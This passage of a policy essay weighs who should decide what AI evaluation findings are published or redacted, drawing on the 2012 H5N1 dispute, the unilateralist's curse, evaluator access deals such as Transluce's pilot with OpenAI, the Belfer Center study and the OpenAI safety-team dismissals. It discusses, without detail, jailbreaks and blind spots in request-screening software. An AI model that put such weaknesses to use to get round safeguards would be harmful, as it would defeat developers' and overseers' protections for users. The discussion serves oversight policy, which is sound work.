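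That conclusion does not apply directly to evaluations. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about models, code and methods, and they deliberately counted only the effects on security. Their framework leaves out the main reason to publish an evaluation, which is to let outsiders check a developer's claims. But their questions are still useful. A statement that a model can help with hacking gives an attacker very little to use and may alert defenders who didn't know, whereas a working jailbreak gives an attacker a great deal, and usually only the developer can do anything about it.

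### Four differences from H5N1

| How AI differs | H5N1 argument that weakens | H5N1 argument that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A score contains no method | Redaction removes the part that defenders need | Publicity can attract attackers by itself |
| An attacker needs access to the model | Nobody can undo a publication | The same argument, where the weights are public |
| Developers pay for the work and publish it themselves | The public has a claim to research it paid for | People with a stake in the outcome should not judge alone |
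| Competitors gain from the details | Sharing results widely makes everyone safer | More groups doing risky work means more accidents |

Supporters of full publication in 2012 argued that redaction would remove details that flu surveillance needed. The useful and dangerous parts of an AI evaluation are easier to separate, because critics mostly want the method and the scores, while attackers want the prompts and the answers. Redaction is therefore more reasonable for AI than it was for flu. The separation isn't perfect, since a critic who suspects that the testers wrote poor prompts has to see the prompts.

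The second difference matters most for hosted models, which people use through the company's own computers. Osterholm's warning that "you can't unring a bell" applied to Fouchier's methods because they would keep working whatever anyone did next. Someone who reads that a hosted model gives expert virology advice still has to get that advice from it, and the company can strengthen its safeguards or close the person's account. If the weights are public, the company can do neither, and Osterholm's argument applies in full. Relying on access control also makes it dangerous to publish some information that had no equivalent in the H5N1 papers, such as the blind spots of the software that screens users' requests.

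One argument for publishing the flu papers was that nature might produce a similar virus anyway, so people should prepare. In AI, the comparable risk comes from competing developers, many of which Anthropic expected to match Mythos Preview within a year. The argument for warning people is arguably stronger for AI than it was for flu, because nobody could say whether a contagious H5N1 would ever evolve.

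Who funds and publishes the research changes what an overseer has to do. The US government set up its biosecurity advisory board in 2004 to advise on federally funded research, according to the National Academies. The flu researchers wanted to publish everything, and the board had to decide whether to hold them back. An AI developer may be just as eager to publish a reassuring result, but it has good commercial reasons to keep an alarming one quiet. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that these companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. A board that could only advise against publication would therefore be of little use, because somebody also needs the power to make the companies publish.

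The H5N1 dispute is least useful for thinking about competition between companies. Flu researchers wanted other laboratories to learn from their results, whereas Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to stop other AI companies from learning from it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers deliberate misuse and sets aside the wider dangers of a technology spreading. The closest argument from 2012 came from the advisory board, which worried that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and that one of them would have an accident. An AI company that hurries to copy a competitor's methods could also have an accident. That risk is a reason to withhold the methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold a plain statement of how dangerous a model is.

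### One willing publisher

Whoever decides whether to publish a sensitive finding may discover that another group has already published it. If several groups hold the same finding and any of them can release it, the outcome depends on the group least worried about the danger. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten teams have the same finding, releasing it would do more harm than good, and each team has a 10% chance of wrongly believing the opposite. If each team can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If at least six teams had to agree to publish, the chance of publication would be about 1 in 7,000. Real teams read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so voting would help less than this, but it would still help.

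While OpenAI was holding back the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. The students wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. Evaluators have also disagreed about what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to the most vulnerable models, but Gray Swan publishes a ranking of them.

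People who publish often argue that somebody else was about to do so anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this excuse, because every team could use it, and the finding would then come out even if they all thought it dangerous. They suggest that researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They do, however, consider whether an attacker could make the discovery unaided. Ana, the reviewer in the earlier example, could therefore still take into account that the criminal group would probably find the technique by itself, but not that another evaluator would have published it next month.

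If any of the ten teams can block a finding that the public ought to have, the same arithmetic gives a 65% chance that at least one wrongly does. Which error is more likely depends on how many people have the information. Thousands of people can discover a jailbreak for a public model, so the main risk is that one of them posts it. Only the developer and perhaps one evaluator know how an internal model performed, so the main risk in that case is that the developer blocks a result that others need.

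### The developer

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can fix a weakness before describing it. It also already has the information, so letting it decide what to publish doesn't create another place where the information could leak. These are good reasons to let it propose redactions.

They are weaker reasons to let the company have the final word. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI companies that evaluate themselves to drug firms that approve their own drugs. It praises several of the AI companies' self-evaluations as sophisticated and open, but argues that quality can't fix the problem because the company is still judging itself.

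A developer could reply that it will commit before the test to what it will publish. That would cover most reports, but the developer would still decide alone what to do about unexpected dangerous results.

### External evaluators

Outside evaluators have much of the same expertise and don't sell models. Their reputations also depend on finding problems, at least among people who read their reports.

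However, evaluators need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that they often get limited access, limited information and little time. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers also thought it fell short.

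Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal to OpenAI, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about OpenAI's internal models. In return, Transluce can tell readers which requests OpenAI refused and whether any restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions.

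Some critics also doubt that evaluators are neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophe from AI. An evaluator can be independent of a company and still have strong views. Cotra gives the best answer, which is to publish the evidence, but that is hard to do if the developer controls it.

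### The Belfer Center's study

Publishing a finding does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. A study from a Harvard research centre, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. Its researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They then narrowed these down:

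| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about a named model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers set beforehand | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate response on public record | 154 (86%) |

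A company's response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and credited the evaluation. Governments did little more than companies. The researchers found some use of the evidence in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of the warnings, because a company may fix a weakness quietly or credit its own staff. It may also fix a problem that an evaluator raised privately, which might leave no published finding to count. xAI's new safeguards after the Virology Capabilities Test would count only if xAI itself had documented them and credited the study. Stephen Casper, one of the Belfer Center study's four authors, has also argued elsewhere for giving evaluators more access, so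 the conclusion fits a position Casper already held.

Still, the study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a published warning led to anything. This weakens the case for making evaluators the sole decision-makers, because the power to publish is of limited use if a company doesn't have to reply. The researchers compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs. A modest version would require a developer to answer each serious finding publicly within a fixed time, even if only to disagree.

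### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company also relies on employees to explain what it is looking at. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

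The two sides disagree about whether contact with METR contributed to the firings. Korbak reported being told, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns to the press about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

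OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the specific reasons.

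Wang's case seems to have been separate. Wang reported that OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. By Wang's account, OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and Wang had asked IT to remove it once it was no longer needed.

Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. Korbak's account of a private conversation is compatible with OpenAI's statement, since a company could object to how someone shared information without objecting to METR receiving it. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the material it was trying to protect. But it could probably describe the type of breach without revealing that material, and it hasn't done so.

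The three warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end that work, since METR was among the four organisations it announced in November. Critics consider the access too narrow, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the cause.

The case matters for publication even if OpenAI was right. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will sensibly tell it less, and the published report will have no redactions to show readers that information is missing. A written agreement could specify what designated employees may share and require the company to tell the evaluator why it has removed a contact. The evaluator could then at least report that it had lost a source partway through the evaluation.

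### A government agency

A government agency can combine test results with intelligence about who is planning attacks, which neither a company nor a non-profit can easily do. A legislature can also give the agency the power to see everything. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can test unreleased models, publish useful results and keep companies' cooperation.

Agencies have interests of their own, though. The National Institutes of Health managed the board that judged research it had paid for, and the White House is withholding even the general rules of its testing programme. An intelligence agency might want to keep a software flaw secret so that it can use the flaw itself. Agencies can also lack expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that regulators can require an evaluation but rarely know enough to design one, although this is less true of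 the British institute or the National Security Agency than of most regulators.

Defenders of agencies can fairly answer that nobody else could recognise some of the dangers. A software company may not know that a flaw in its product would let somebody shut down a power station. This is a good reason to ask an agency what is hazardous and to give its answer a lot of weight, but it doesn't follow that the agency should decide how much the public learns about its own programme.

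### Legislatures and courts

Legislators answer to the people who would suffer if a developer made the wrong decision about publication, and they can write rules that bind everyone. They can also embarrass a company. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited an independent audit" of the Hugging Face incident.

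A letter can't compel an answer, as the House of Commons committee found when Anthropic declined to send it METR's evidence. A formal order might get the documents, but committees have many members and staff, some of whom may want to use a secret against their opponents. No legislature has time to examine the redactions in every system card, and most legislators would not know which virology details were dangerous.

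Courts are better at handling a particular secret. A judge can read a disputed passage in private, hear both sides and give reasons for the ruling. But a court can't act until somebody sues, and most of the laws discussed so far give outsiders no right to sue a company over a redaction. Public records lawsuits can obtain only records the government holds, and even then they may produce very little, as Protect Democracy has found.

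Legislatures and courts therefore suit a supporting role. A legislature can decide in advance what developers must publish and who checks them, and courts can hear complaints that the checker broke the rules.

### An independent panel

A panel like the H5N1 advisory board can bring together people who know about weapons, public health, publishing and the relevant science. Because members have to persuade one another, one person who is too relaxed or too fearful is less likely to decide the outcome. Unlike the health department's later panel, the board published its reasons, including the minority's.

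The board's record is not encouraging in other respects. It could only give advice, and it reversed itself partly because nobody had a way to share the details selectively. It was also slow by AI standards. About eight months passed between the start of its review and publication of Fouchier's paper, while AI developers release new models every few weeks or months.

A panel for AI could avoid some of this by setting rules for categories of information and examining only disputed redactions. For instance, it could require developers always to publish the number of questions in an evaluation and never to publish a working jailbreak. With few cases to review, it might answer within two or three weeks. It should have its own staff and money, and the power to require publication as well as restrict it. Restricted sharing, the middle option that disappeared in 2012, is also easier to keep available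 for AI, because companies and government institutes already share sensitive results under agreement.

Finding members for a panel would be difficult because the people who best understand these models often work for a developer, have recently left one, or hope to join one. Relying on them alone would invite Osterholm's complaint about experts who have a stake in the outcome. A workable panel might call them as witnesses and leave the vote to scientists, security specialists and lawyers from outside the industry, although these members would sometimes miss a technical point that an insider would have caught.

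### Who can contest a redaction

At present the evaluator is usually the only outsider who knows what a developer has removed, so it is the natural party to object. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets it dispute redactions, first with a contact at OpenAI, then with OpenAI's executives, and then with the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

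Having the committee to ask is better than having nobody, because it can compare both versions and will see the results on internal models that Transluce can't publish. But it belongs to the organisation whose secrets are in dispute, and the published terms don't set a deadline for an answer or specify that the committee can overrule the executives. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also hesitate to keep objecting, as METR acknowledged about its own position at Anthropic.

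Other people should therefore be able to object, such as a legislative committee or a researcher who can show why the missing passage matters. They would not have to see the passage, because the panel, or whoever hears the appeal, could read it and publish a short answer, for example that the passage describes an unrepaired weakness and does not contradict the developer's conclusion.

If anyone could appeal a redaction, a competitor could file objections to learn what a rival was hiding, and even a careful answer would reveal something. Developers might also get more requests than they could handle after every release. The panel could limit these problems by accepting only objections that identify a safety claim the redaction makes impossible to check. Under that rule, it would have accepted a challenge to the redacted analysis of research bottlenecks at Anthropic, because readers could not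 judge METR's conclusion without that analysis. It would reject a request from someone who only wanted to know how Anthropic trains its models.

### When secrecy should end

Many redactions are justified only for a time. When a developer or panel redacts something, it could therefore set an end date or a condition for lifting the redaction. The right condition depends on why the material is dangerous.

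| Withheld material | When to release it |
|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats safeguards | When the affected developers have fixed it, or on a final date if they don't |
| Ordinary test questions | When evaluators stop using the test |
| Results on an internal model | When the company releases the model, or on a fixed date if it never does |
| Evidence that could help competitors | After a fixed number of months |
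| Steps that would help someone make a biological weapon | Only when an effective defence is in place, which may be never |

If publication must wait for a fix and there is no deadline, a developer has a reason to delay, because it can keep an embarrassing weakness secret by not fixing it. But a deadline that applies whether or not the weakness is fixed may expose users who are still waiting for a repair. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws gives developers time for a fix but sets a deadline, and allows extensions when somebody is making a real effort to repair the flaw.

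OpenAI wants some delay of this kind. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A limited delay is reasonable for a jailbreak, but less so for behaviour that nobody knows how to fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, does not commit to strict timelines. It allows publication if, for example, the vendor agrees or there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Evidence of attacks is a sensible reason to end secrecy early for AI models too, because users then have more to gain from a warning and attackers have less to learn from it.

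If an outsider has to request the material once the date arrives, much of it will stay secret for good, since few people will remember what a company redacted two years earlier. It would be better to publish everything except the weapons details automatically on that date, unless the developer persuades the panel to extend the delay. The developer knows why it wanted the secrecy, so it can best explain whether the reason still holds.
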